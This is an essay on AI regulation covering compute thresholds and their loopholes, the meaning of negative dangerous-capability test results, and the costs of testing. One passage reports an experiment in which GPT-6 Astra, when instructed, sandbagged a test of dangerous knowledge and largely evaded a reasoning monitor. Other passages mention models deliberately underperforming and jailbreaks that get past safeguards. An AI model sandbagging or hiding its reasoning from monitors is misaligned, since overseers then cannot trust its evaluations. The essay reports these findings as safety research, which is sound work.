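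A fixed threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow. Epoch AI counted two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020, but more than 40 released in 2023. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 entries. Only two have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

A 2025 forecast extrapolated the trend to the end of 2028. Its median estimates were 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% confidence interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 FLOP (45 to 148). There were 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, so reaching 165 would require the count to double about every 18 months.

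Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) predicts faster growth at the higher threshold. It projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. At a constant growth rate between those dates, the count would reach nearly 120 at the end of 2028, well above the other forecast's median of 81 but within its interval. Even Epoch's projection for the start of 2027 ranges from about 10 to about 80, depending on investment and how many companies stay near the frontier.

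If a law required a separate evaluation for every model variant, its regulator could face many more tests than these figures suggest. Epoch AI's projection counts only new training runs. It treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3.

A threshold that moves with the frontier would keep the testing workload steadier. The forecast to 2028 also estimated how many models would fall within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The median stayed between 14 and 16, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. If the largest run takes 10^27 FLOP, a threshold set at a tenth of it is 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run then grows fourfold each year, the threshold reaches 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP after two years.

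A threshold that rises with the largest training runs suits a regulator looking for new dangers, but it can leave models with known dangers untested. Suppose that models trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP can help an amateur make a biological weapon. A new model of that size would need a test in the first year but not two years later, although it would be just as dangerous. A developer also couldn't be sure in advance whether its model would be covered, because a rival's larger run could raise the threshold.

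Heim and Koessler think it is unclear whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it. Evidence that models just above the threshold are safe is a reason to raise it. So is cheaper computation, because it brings in companies less able to pay for tests. Society's ability to cope with an attack also matters, since a capability becomes less dangerous once defences improve.

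### What counts as training compute

Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the model crosses a threshold of 10^25 only if both stages count. The EU's AI Act counts both. The FRONTIER Act also counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning along with the original training run, but its threshold is ten times higher.

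Heim and Koessler would count only the 8 × 10^24 FLOP used in pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, and that regulators can't keep recalculating the total as different companies fine-tune a model. They also argued in 2024 that later stages add little compute, which has become less true as post-training has grown.

The main principle in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) is to count all the computation a developer spends on a project, including training a teacher model for distillation, preparing data and running experiments that are later abandoned. If the developer in the example also spent 6 × 10^24 FLOP on a teacher and 2 × 10^24 on abandoned versions, the total would be 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

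DeepSeek-V3 shows how much a narrow count can leave out. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million, but according to Casper and colleagues, that figure excluded the cost of training R1, and V3 owed much of its ability to distillation from R1. They disagree mainly with the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, which recommends leaving out repeated computations and discarded versions. Neither proposal comes from a disinterested party. The Forum's members would benefit from a lower count, while Casper and Bailey held fellowships from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation and where Schreier works.

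Casper and colleagues make two exceptions to their broad count. Developers could exclude freely available models and datasets made by others, because they often can't find out how much compute went into them. They could also exclude work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing for national security dangers. Otherwise a developer just below the threshold would have a reason to skip that work. But many activities make a model both safer and more capable, so developers would have to justify each exclusion in an itemised report that auditors could check.

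Even a broad rule leaves hard cases. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask how to treat a model that keeps learning while customers use it, since counting all that computation would eventually push almost any popular model over the threshold. They also ask whether a rule should cover a model that uses little compute itself but depends on a more efficient design discovered by a covered model. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model might need a test in one state but not another.

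### Ways to stay under the threshold

*Beyond Training* lists four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for building a highly capable model while staying below a training compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components from other models, or enlarge a trained model instead of starting again. It can also train with less compute and use more at inference to make up the difference. Counting compute across the whole project addresses the first three techniques if the developer made the earlier models itself. It doesn't address inference, and if the earlier models came free from someone else, their compute falls under the exception for open resources.

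That exception creates another loophole, because a developer could publish a half-finished model, download it again and claim that its compute no longer counted. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the same developer released in, for example, the six months before the project began. They also treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, so that partners can't each train part of a model and stay below the threshold.

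A separate cost trigger would make some of these manoeuvres less useful. Machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of computation, so a developer could lower its compute by hiring people to write data instead, which costs more but takes no computation. Casper and colleagues recommend that crossing either a cost or a compute threshold should be enough to trigger the requirements. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered only models that crossed both, so a developer could have avoided it by staying below either one.

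Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a newsletter post, argues that thresholds give developers another reason to use less compute. Most already have a strong one because compute is expensive. The extra incentive probably matters most near the threshold, where a small cut in compute could avoid months of testing. A company planning a run ten times larger than the threshold would have to give up too much capability to get under it.

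### When an update makes a new model

Developers change their models long after release, so a law also has to say which changes require another assessment. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, uses the term "substantial modification" for a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Examples include releasing the model's weights, letting customers fine-tune it or adding a new feature. None of these requires further training by the developer, but each can change what people can do with the model. Releasing the weights, for instance, lets users remove safeguards.

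The bill's definition of "substantial modification" is partly circular, because a change counts if it makes an assessment necessary, but the developer needs to know whether the change counts to decide whether to do an assessment. The regulator would have 180 days to write clearer criteria. The bill also uses the term when it lists the training whose compute counts towards the threshold, although the definition is about deployment. If the criteria don't resolve this, a developer could argue that an unusual kind of further training is not a substantial modification and leave its compute out of the total.

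A rule based on compute would be easier to apply. SB 1047 took this approach to fine-tuning, with the thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million described earlier. But if the compute threshold applied to each update separately, a developer could make five updates of 10^25 operations each and never reach it, although together they would exceed it by two-thirds. The threshold would have to apply to the total compute used for all updates since the last evaluation. Even then, the rule would miss deployment changes such as access to new tools, which may add dangerous abilities without any training.

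The law could instead require new tests whenever an update makes a model materially more capable. This condition is more closely related to risk, but checking it requires measuring the updated model. A developer could compare the two versions on a cheap screening test, but might miss a gain in a narrow skill that the test didn't cover.

### Other ways to choose

Ball and Ramakrishnan would select companies instead of models. In their sample text, a developer is covered if it spends more than $1 billion in a year on research and development of highly general AI. They argue that the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology, so legislators would need to revise this threshold less often. The threshold would also cover small but capable models such as o3-mini if a large company made them.

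Their stronger argument is that some risks don't come from any single model. A company might run hundreds of small models together, use a powerful model internally, or fail to stop an employee from stealing the design of a better training algorithm. A duty that applies to the company can cover all of these cases. It would not apply to start-ups, and the government could concentrate its few experts on the companies that spend the most.

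However, a company threshold doesn't determine which models to test. A large developer may produce dozens of versions a year, and evaluating them all could cost more than a compute-based duty. The law would still need a second rule to choose among them, and compute is an obvious candidate. A company threshold would also miss a small firm that distils or fine-tunes a dangerous model for a few million dollars. It would create its own accounting disputes too, such as whether the cost of a data centre used partly for customers counts as research spending.

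Selecting models by measured capability would be the most direct approach, but it would require testing every model first. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such a rule would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would subject them to the law. Ordinary benchmarks partly solve the first problem, because most developers already measure general skills such as coding. A regulator could require a full evaluation of any model that scores as well as those above the compute threshold. Fenwick points out that the AI Act already allows benchmarks to be used to place a model in its strictest category, so staying below 10^25 FLOP may not be enough to avoid it. A developer that wanted to avoid a full evaluation could still report weak scores or leave out the relevant benchmarks.

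Mixed triggers combine these measures, and their results depend heavily on whether the law requires a model to meet every condition or just one. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, or with user numbers to catch the most widely used. Suppose that developers release 100 models in a year, four of them dangerous. Twelve models cross a compute threshold, ten reach a certain benchmark score and four do both. Each measure catches three dangerous models, including two that meet both conditions. A law that requires both conditions would test four models and miss two dangerous ones. If either condition were enough, the law would test 18 models, including all four dangerous ones and 14 harmless ones.

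## What a negative result establishes

A negative result from a dangerous-capability evaluation of one of those 18 models directly supports only the claim that the evaluators did not find the capability. It is easy to confuse this with the model lacking the capability or being safe to release.

A model that lacks the capability can still be unsafe to release, because it may have another dangerous ability that nobody tested or may do damage with ordinary abilities by ignoring its instructions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, which cover behaviour as well as capabilities. A company may also release a model that has a dangerous capability. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the company's highest threshold for cyber capability,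 but that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

### From "not found" to "not there"

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers usually test for danger. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, try to get the model to do them, and restrict the model if it succeeds. If the model fails, they implicitly assume that it probably has no dangerous capability and is therefore safe to deploy. *Declare and Justify* breaks this assumption into parts and argues that developers should have to defend each one.

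A negative result can rule out a danger only if the evaluators have thought of every route to harm that matters. For misuse, those are the routes that malicious people would find, which are hard to anticipate if those people work for a hostile state. Anticipating the routes may be harder still for a model that acts by itself, because the model could notice one that no human has considered.

The proxy task must also test a skill that the dangerous task requires. To judge whether GPT-6 Astra could help an expert create a new biological threat, OpenAI tested it on tasks such as predicting how mutations change a protein's function (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). A low score is reassuring only if nobody could create such a threat without that skill. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a later test in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless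 organisms in a simulated laboratory. Evaluators have good reasons to use harmless organisms and simulations, but each substitution adds another way for a model's performance on the proxy to differ from its performance on the real task.

A negative result is also unreliable if the test failed to draw out what the model can do. Two OpenAI models with the same trained parameters show how much this can affect a result. GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI offers only to approved organisations, refuses fewer requests than GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that, on a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. Both scores are below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counts each refusal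 as a correct answer, to allow for knowledge that the refusals may hide, GPT-Rosalind-6 scores 85% and passes the threshold.

A model might also fail on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate failures. The same monitor caught nearly all deliberate failures by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. The experiment is evidence that Astra can sandbag when instructed, but not that it does so without instruction.

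Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify assuming that their tests for misuse elicit a model's capabilities adequately. Evaluators can give themselves an advantage over the public, for instance by testing a version without safety training and fine-tuning it, while customers get only monitored access. But to assess the risk from a model acting by itself, evaluators have to get close to the limit of what it can do, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way for evaluators to know that they have.

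Finally, the tested model must be the released one. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5-Pro as a separate product, which ran the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but used far more computation per answer. According to Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT 5.5*, OpenAI tested Pro separately only where it thought the difference mattered. Models can also change during testing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside evaluation that began on 26 October, three weeks before release. With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of biological orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The change made the model safer, but results from the early variant no longer applied to the product.

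A test can be weak even if each of these assumptions is fairly likely to hold. As an invented example, suppose there is a 95% chance that the evaluators covered the relevant threat, a 90% chance that their proxy is valid, an 80% chance that they elicited the capability and a 90% chance that they tested what the developer releases. If all four must hold for the test to find a dangerous capability, its sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 62%.

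Developers sometimes also use a negative result to predict that the next model will be safe. They look for precursor abilities, such as basic programming, that should appear before dangerous ones, such as writing complicated sabotage code. This works only if the precursor must come first and the gap is long enough for someone to run a test before the dangerous ability appears. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently predict the size of that gap or be sure that there is one.

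They want regulators to require a published list of assumptions, with a justification for each and a review by outside experts. If the justifications were inadequate, development would have to stop. Since they also think many of the assumptions cannot be justified today, their rule could halt development whatever the tests found. That fits the views of their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt. A regulator could adopt the list without the automatic halt and treat each weak assumption as a reason to lower its estimate of the test's sensitivity.

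### How far a negative moves the probability

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model has a capability after a negative result. If p is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then

P(capable, given a negative) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose that 2% of models have a dangerous capability, and that a test for it has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5% (these figures are invented). Out of 1,000 models, 20 have the capability, and the test detects 12 of them and misses eight. It also wrongly flags 49 of the 980 harmless models and clears the other 931. Eight of the 939 models that test negative are therefore dangerous, so a negative result lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 2% to about 0.85%. Of the 61 models that test positive, 12 are dangerous, or about 20%, so about four in five alarms are false despite the 5%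 false-alarm rate.

If the base rate is instead 40%, as it might be for the successor to a model that came close to the capability threshold, the same test finds 240 of the 400 dangerous models and misses 160. It clears 570 of the 600 harmless ones. The probability that a model is dangerous after a negative result is then 160 out of 730, or about 22%. A negative result from this test leaves a low probability of danger only if that probability was low to begin with.

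A negative from a more sensitive test, one with 95% sensitivity, would lower the 40% to about 3.4%. Two negatives from independent tests with 60% sensitivity would lower the 40% to about 11%. But two teams that use the same proxy tasks and prompts will tend to miss the same things, so the second negative will usually lower the probability by less than an independent one would, and it adds nothing if their misses always coincide.

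A positive result can be less doubtful than the 20% suggests, because some tests have almost no false alarms. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing attack code for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have been in the model's training data, which would have made the score a false alarm. So it built a new test from 20 newer flaws, during which the model found and used two previously unknown ones. In expert-led tests against a hardened browser, the model also built an attack that ran commands on the host computer. A working attack on a previously unknown flaw is close to proof of the capability, whatever the base rate. Biology has no safe equivalent, because nobody can responsibly let a model help build a real weapon to see whether it works.

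### When a test is worth its price

Whether to run a test depends on what the developer would do without it. Let H be the harm to expect from releasing a capable model without protection, S the cost of fully effective safeguards and T the cost of the test, all in the same units. If the model has the capability with probability p and the test is perfect, there are three choices with these expected costs:

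- release without testing: pH
- apply safeguards without testing: S
- test, and apply safeguards only after a positive: T + pS

Suppose a model has probability p of being dangerous, testing it costs T, safeguards cost S, and releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes harm costing H. Testing first and adding safeguards only if the result is positive has an expected cost of T + pS. This is less than the expected cost of releasing the model untested, pH, if p is greater than T/(H − S). It is less than the cost of safeguarding the model untested, S, if p is less than 1 − T/S. Outside that range, the test costs more than the information is worth.

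An imperfect test misses some dangerous models and causes some needless safeguards, so its expected cost is

T + psS + p(1 − s)H + (1 − p)fS.

Testing is then worthwhile if p lies between (T + fS) / [s(H − S) + fS] and (S − T − fS) / [(1 − s)H + sS − fS]. The table uses invented values of H = 1,000 and S = 50.

| Test | Cost T | Release untested below | Apply safeguards untested above |
|---|---|---|---|
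| Perfect | 5 | 0.5% | 90% |
| Perfect | 25 | 2.6% | 50% |
| 60% sensitivity, 5% false alarms | 5 | 1.3% | 10% |
| 60% sensitivity, 5% false alarms | 25 | 4.8% | 5.3% |

A fivefold rise in price narrows the useful range of the perfect test but almost eliminates that of the imperfect one. Poor test quality narrows the range mostly at the upper end. With these values, safeguards are worth applying once the probability exceeds S/H, or 5%. If the probability starts above about 11%, a negative from the imperfect test still leaves it above 5%, so the developer should apply safeguards whatever the result, and even a free test would not help with this decision. The model with a base rate of 40% is far above that level, but the one with a base rate of 2% is worth testing.

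H is easy to misjudge because it depends on both the size of the harm and the chance that it happens. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets the company's capability thresholds, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But most releases of a capable model would not cause harm on that scale. If the damage would be $200 billion and releasing an unprotected capable model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing it, H is $200 million. In the same proportions as the table, S would then be $10 million and the cheaper test would cost $1 million. If the chance is instead one in 100, H is ten times as large, which makes testing worthwhile at much lower probabilities.

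### Where the medical analogy is weak

This reasoning comes from medicine. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derived two such limits for doctors. A doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability of disease is below the "testing threshold", and treat without testing if it is above the "test-treatment threshold". The test is worth running only between the two. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

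Doctors can often look up how common a disease is among similar patients, but nobody has a comparable record for AI models. There have been few generations of models, and evaluators rarely learn for certain which ones had the capability. The base rate is therefore a judgement, usually based on how the previous model did. A model may also be able to underperform on purpose, which a patient can't do on a blood test.

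The doctor's patient bears both the disease and the side effects, but in AI the developer usually pays for the safeguards while the public suffers most of the harm. A developer that counts only a tenth of the harm would use H = 100 in the first row of the table, which would raise the threshold below which it sees no reason to test from 0.5% to 10%.

*The threshold model revisited* identifies two faults in the original model, even within medicine. The model counts outcomes twice if doctors define the disease partly by the outcomes that treatment should prevent, and it leaves out the decision-maker's values. Some AI laws could lead to the same double counting. If a law defines a dangerous capability by its chance of killing many people, as the FRONTIER Act does for catastrophic risk, that chance affects both p and H. Values matter too, because a government may reasonably pay more to avoid one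 disaster with 10,000 deaths than to avoid 10,000 deaths in separate accidents.

Evaluators can also learn about other models from a test on one model. Anthropic explained in June 2026 that it judged Claude Sonnet 5 not to have reached its threshold for automated AI research partly because the model scored below the stronger Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. The formulas leave out this benefit, so they undervalue testing the strongest model in a family. However, a mistaken negative for the strongest model would carry over to all the models that developers compare with it.

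### What developers have found so far

Critics who say mandatory testing wastes effort assume that most tests find nothing. That was roughly true at first. In 2023 and 2024, the system cards that developers published with new models mostly reported little uplift, meaning help beyond what a person could get without the model.

In 2025, some developers could no longer report a clear negative result. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes trials in which people tried to plan how to acquire biological weapons, expert red-teaming, virology tasks and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic was "unable to rule out" that the model gave enough help to require the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-3, and it released the model with them. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological risk that year with ChatGPT agent.

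In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cyber capability, the level below Critical in its framework. In March it applied the safeguards for that level to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). In April Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model could find serious flaws in every major operating system and browser. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, accepts Anthropic's account, partly because large technology and security firms agreed to use the model to repair their software.

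The table gives developers' conclusions about five more recent releases. The first row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the third from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusions about GPT-6.2.

| Model and date | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, July 2026 | Treated as High | Treated as High | Below High |
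| GPT-6 Astra, September | Treated as High; below Critical | Critical | Below High |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | Treated as able to help make known weapons (CB-1), not new ones (CB-2) | No sign that it can develop new kinds of attack | Far from replacing Anthropic's researchers |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | High | Critical | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, November | High | Critical | Below High |

None of these models got a clearly negative result in biology. Negative results remain mainly at higher capability levels, such as helping experts create new weapons, and, for most models, in automating AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released externally with a High rating for AI self-improvement. OpenAI has raised its rating of GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for vetted users, from High to Critical. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, researchers used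 it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser.

OpenAI applied its High safeguards to GPT-6 Astra as a precaution, without claiming to have shown that the model could help a novice make a weapon. It added that laboratory studies with human participants might change its conclusion. Astra scored above the indicative thresholds on three of OpenAI's four biology tests for the High level. On a set of virology questions it scored 55.8%, above a threshold of 31% based on experts' results. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols it scored 41.4%, below the 54% threshold, and still fell short when OpenAI counted refusals as successes. OpenAI thought that two of the three tests Astra passed might be saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish between strong models.

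Easy tests are useful mainly while models fail them. A model that cannot answer basic questions about laboratory work is unlikely to guide a novice through a dangerous experiment, so a negative result is fairly convincing. Passing removes that reassurance but does not show that the model is dangerous. Evaluators then need harder tests, but a model may fail a harder test and still be dangerous. This may explain why evaluators' conclusions moved from "little uplift" to "cannot rule out" without anyone showing that a novice had gained the ability to make a weapon.

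Anthropic based its negative CB-2 result for Claude Opus 5.5 on both a low score and its finding that the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and shared several of that model's weaknesses, which limited its ability to replace scarce human experts. Outsiders can dispute that specific finding, but it would no longer support a negative result if the next model lacked those weaknesses. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that, as far as its reviewers knew, the newest automated test in the set dated from May 2026, before Mythos 5.1.

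Thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the company's thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Negative results from before and after such a change may establish different things, even if they appear under the same heading. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, describes Anthropic's move away from ruling capabilities in or out towards broader judgements of overall risk. Broader judgements can take in more evidence but are harder to check.

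### Safeguards in place of proof

A developer that cannot rule out a capability can apply precautionary safeguards and release the model anyway. In the cost calculation, this means incurring S without waiting for a clear answer. It makes sense once the model is likely enough to have the capability, and evaluators no longer have to prove that the capability is absent. They instead have to show that the safeguards work, which they can try to do by attacking them.

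The formulas assume that safeguards are fully effective, and real ones are not. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Other filters supplement those refusals, so 8.5% is not the rate at which attackers would succeed, but some attempts will still get through. Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes users who asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons. The safeguards blocked most of the requests, but some users received step-by-step answers that a person with high-school biology could follow.

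Suppose that safeguards prevent only 90% of the harm. With the values used above, a capable model would still cause 100 units of expected harm after the developer had spent 50 on protection. If the model has a 40% probability of having the capability, the expected loss from safeguarding it without a test is 50 + 0.4 × 100, or 90, compared with 400 from releasing it unprotected. But if the model's benefits are worth less than 90, the developer should not release it. Better knowledge of the capability can matter for the decision to release even when it would not affect whether to apply safeguards.

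Precautionary safeguards also burden legitimate users. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. Anthropic accepted a temporarily wider safety margin for Claude Opus 5.5 while it tried to reduce false alarms from its filters. A convincing negative result would let a developer remove such restrictions, so it can be worth obtaining even after the safeguards are in place.

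### The newest models and the rest

Published test results mostly cover the strongest models from a few companies, while a fixed compute threshold also covers a growing number of other models. Many of these will be well behind the leading models when they are released, so their tests could still be mostly negative even when the leading models get positive or uncertain results.

Weaker models can still be dangerous, however. GPT-5.6 Luna was the cheapest and fastest of its family, and OpenAI treated it as High in both biology and cyber, like the flagship. As older capabilities spread to cheaper models, known dangers will probably become more common among the models that a fixed threshold covers.

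Treating the two groups as one can lead a regulator to the wrong decision for both. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 models cross the threshold in a year. Eight are at the frontier and each have an 80% chance of having the capability, while the other 32 each have a 5% chance. The average is 20%, which is above the 10% limit for the imperfect test at a cost of 5, so the regulator would skip the tests and require safeguards on all 40 models, at a total cost of 2,000. If it treated the groups separately, it would require safeguards on the eight frontier models, at a cost of 400, and test the other 32, at a cost of about 924 including the harm from dangerous models that the tests missed. The total would be about 1,324.

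The calculation favors testing the weaker models, where a negative result can change the decision, and protecting the strongest models without waiting for a result. A compute threshold alone does not separate these two groups, so the regulator would also need to know roughly how each model compares with earlier ones. Ordinary benchmark scores can help show this. Testing frontier models would still be useful at a higher capability threshold, such as help with new weapons, where the answer is less certain and could determine whether the developer should release the model at all.

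## What the tests cost and who pays

The cost of a test (T in the formulas above) includes computation, engineers' time for elicitation, domain experts, human comparison groups, laboratory trials, secure facilities and paperwork. Delay and any harm the tests cause add to the burden.

Under the assumptions below, testing one covered model costs about $2.8 million a year. That is about 3% of the training cost for a frontier company and about 40% for a developer whose training compute is just above 10^25 FLOP. Computation is the easiest part to price because AI companies publish what they charge, but people and laboratories often cost more.

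### Computation

Many tests now use agents, which work through a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine public benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 an attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800, based on cost records from the same leaderboard.

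Costs vary widely around these averages. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists costs of $7.80 to $2,829 for one agent on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass by a frontier model on coding benchmarks costs from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200. Much of the variation comes from the model's price and the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools.

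Paying more does not reliably produce a higher score. On one set of web tasks in the Hugging Face article, one agent got 40% right at a cost of $1,577, and another got 42% right for $171. A law that set a minimum spend on computation would therefore do little to guarantee a thorough test.

One run is rarely enough, because an agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Eight runs would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of testing a single agent on PaperBench to more than $75,000. The article promotes a project for sharing evaluation results, which is a reason to stress the expense, but the multiplication is easy to check.

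These benchmarks measure ordinary skills. Tests for dangerous capabilities can need much more computation, because evaluators want to know the most that a model can do. *More compute, more capability*, an article from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. Some tasks took up to 50 million. The institute had previously stopped each attempt at 2.5 million.

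Kapoor and Stroebl's figures give a rough price for such a test. Their agents used about 2.5 billion tokens for $40,000, or $16 per million. At that price, one pass through 78 cyber tasks would cost at most $3,120 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and $62,400 with a limit of 50 million. Eight passes at the higher limit would cost at most about $500,000. The actual cost would be lower, since an agent that solves a task early stops using tokens, and a developer testing its own model pays only for chips and electricity. An outside evaluator pays the full price unless the developer gives it free access.

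Longer tasks cost even more. AISI estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a person a week. At $16 per million tokens, a single attempt that used a billion would cost $16,000.

This computation quickly becomes cheaper. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. A result that takes $100,000 of computation today might take between about $110 and $11,000 a year later. Evaluators who wait for the lower price learn about the capability only when many users can afford it too.

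### People and laboratories

Engineers have to get the model working properly in each test and, when it fails, work out whether it lacked the ability or the software broke. According to Hugging Face, almost every agent run on two of the leaderboard's benchmarks included at least one failed tool call. Faults in the test environment affected about 40% of runs on two benchmarks. At $10,000 a week each, including overheads, three engineers working for four weeks would cost $120,000. That rate is an assumption, as are the other round staff figures below.

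A human comparison group can cost far more than the computation for the model. RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills from the independent evaluator METR, includes 71 attempts by human experts of up to eight hours each, or at most 568 hours in total. Bowley, in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, puts the rate for a British cyber-security expert at $125 to $190 an hour. At that rate, 568 hours would cost between $71,000 and $108,000. The computation for one pass by an AI agent costs $140 to $840. Bowley's rate comes from a personal blog and is for a different profession, but even at half that rate, 568 hours would cost at least 40 times as much as one pass by the agent.

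Evaluators also need domain experts to write questions, judge answers and try to get dangerous help from the model. Ten experts working for five days at $1,500 a day each would cost $75,000. For biology, evaluators can also run a laboratory trial, in which they randomly assign novices to work with or without an AI model. Hong and colleagues published such a trial with 153 novices in February 2026. If each participant costs $10,000 in pay, supervision, materials and laboratory time, a trial of that size costs about $1.5 million. Such a trial also takes so long that the developer may have replaced the model before the results come out.

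### Security, paperwork and delay

Evaluators often test versions of a model that lack its usual safeguards, and criminals or hostile states would like to steal these versions. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring anyone with access to them to have security in proportion to the damage a theft could cause. A new evaluator would therefore need protected computers and trustworthy staff before it ran its first test.

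A testing duty can bring a lot of paperwork. Under the same proposal, a developer would publish a safety framework, a system card for each significant release and a risk report at least every six months, and would certify each year that it had followed its framework.

European estimates of compliance costs are hard to apply to dangerous-capability testing. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites the European Commission's estimate that the AI Act would add 6% to 10% to the cost of developing "high-risk" systems, a legal category separate from general-purpose models. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates of up to 17% of a system's total cost and, for some types of system, up to €400,000. For a model that cost $100 million to train, 17% would be $17 million, while €400,000 would be less than 0.5% of the training cost.

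The people who made these estimates also had a stake in them. The Commission was proposing the law and had reason to expect modest costs, and *The Brussels Effect* warns that the total could be higher. *Computational Compliance* argues for automating compliance, and high costs strengthen that argument.

Delaying a release can cost a developer more than all other testing expenses. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. For a hypothetical company that earns $500 million a year and expects a new model to raise its revenue by 20%, each 30-day delay would cost about $8.2 million in sales. Tests that run while the company is still preparing the release may cause no delay. But a law with a fixed waiting period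 imposes the cost of delay even on a developer that finishes its tests early.

### Building a test and running it again

Some of these costs arise only once. PaperBench's developers had to divide its 20 papers into 8,316 grading criteria before anyone could run the test. The human attempts on RE-Bench were also a one-off expense, since evaluators can compare each new model with the same results. The costs of computation, elicitation and most paperwork recur with each new model.

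If a test costs F to build and r for each run, the average cost per run over n runs is F/n + r. If F is $500,000 and r is $350,000, the average is $600,000 per run when evaluators use the test twice and $375,000 per run when they use it 20 times.

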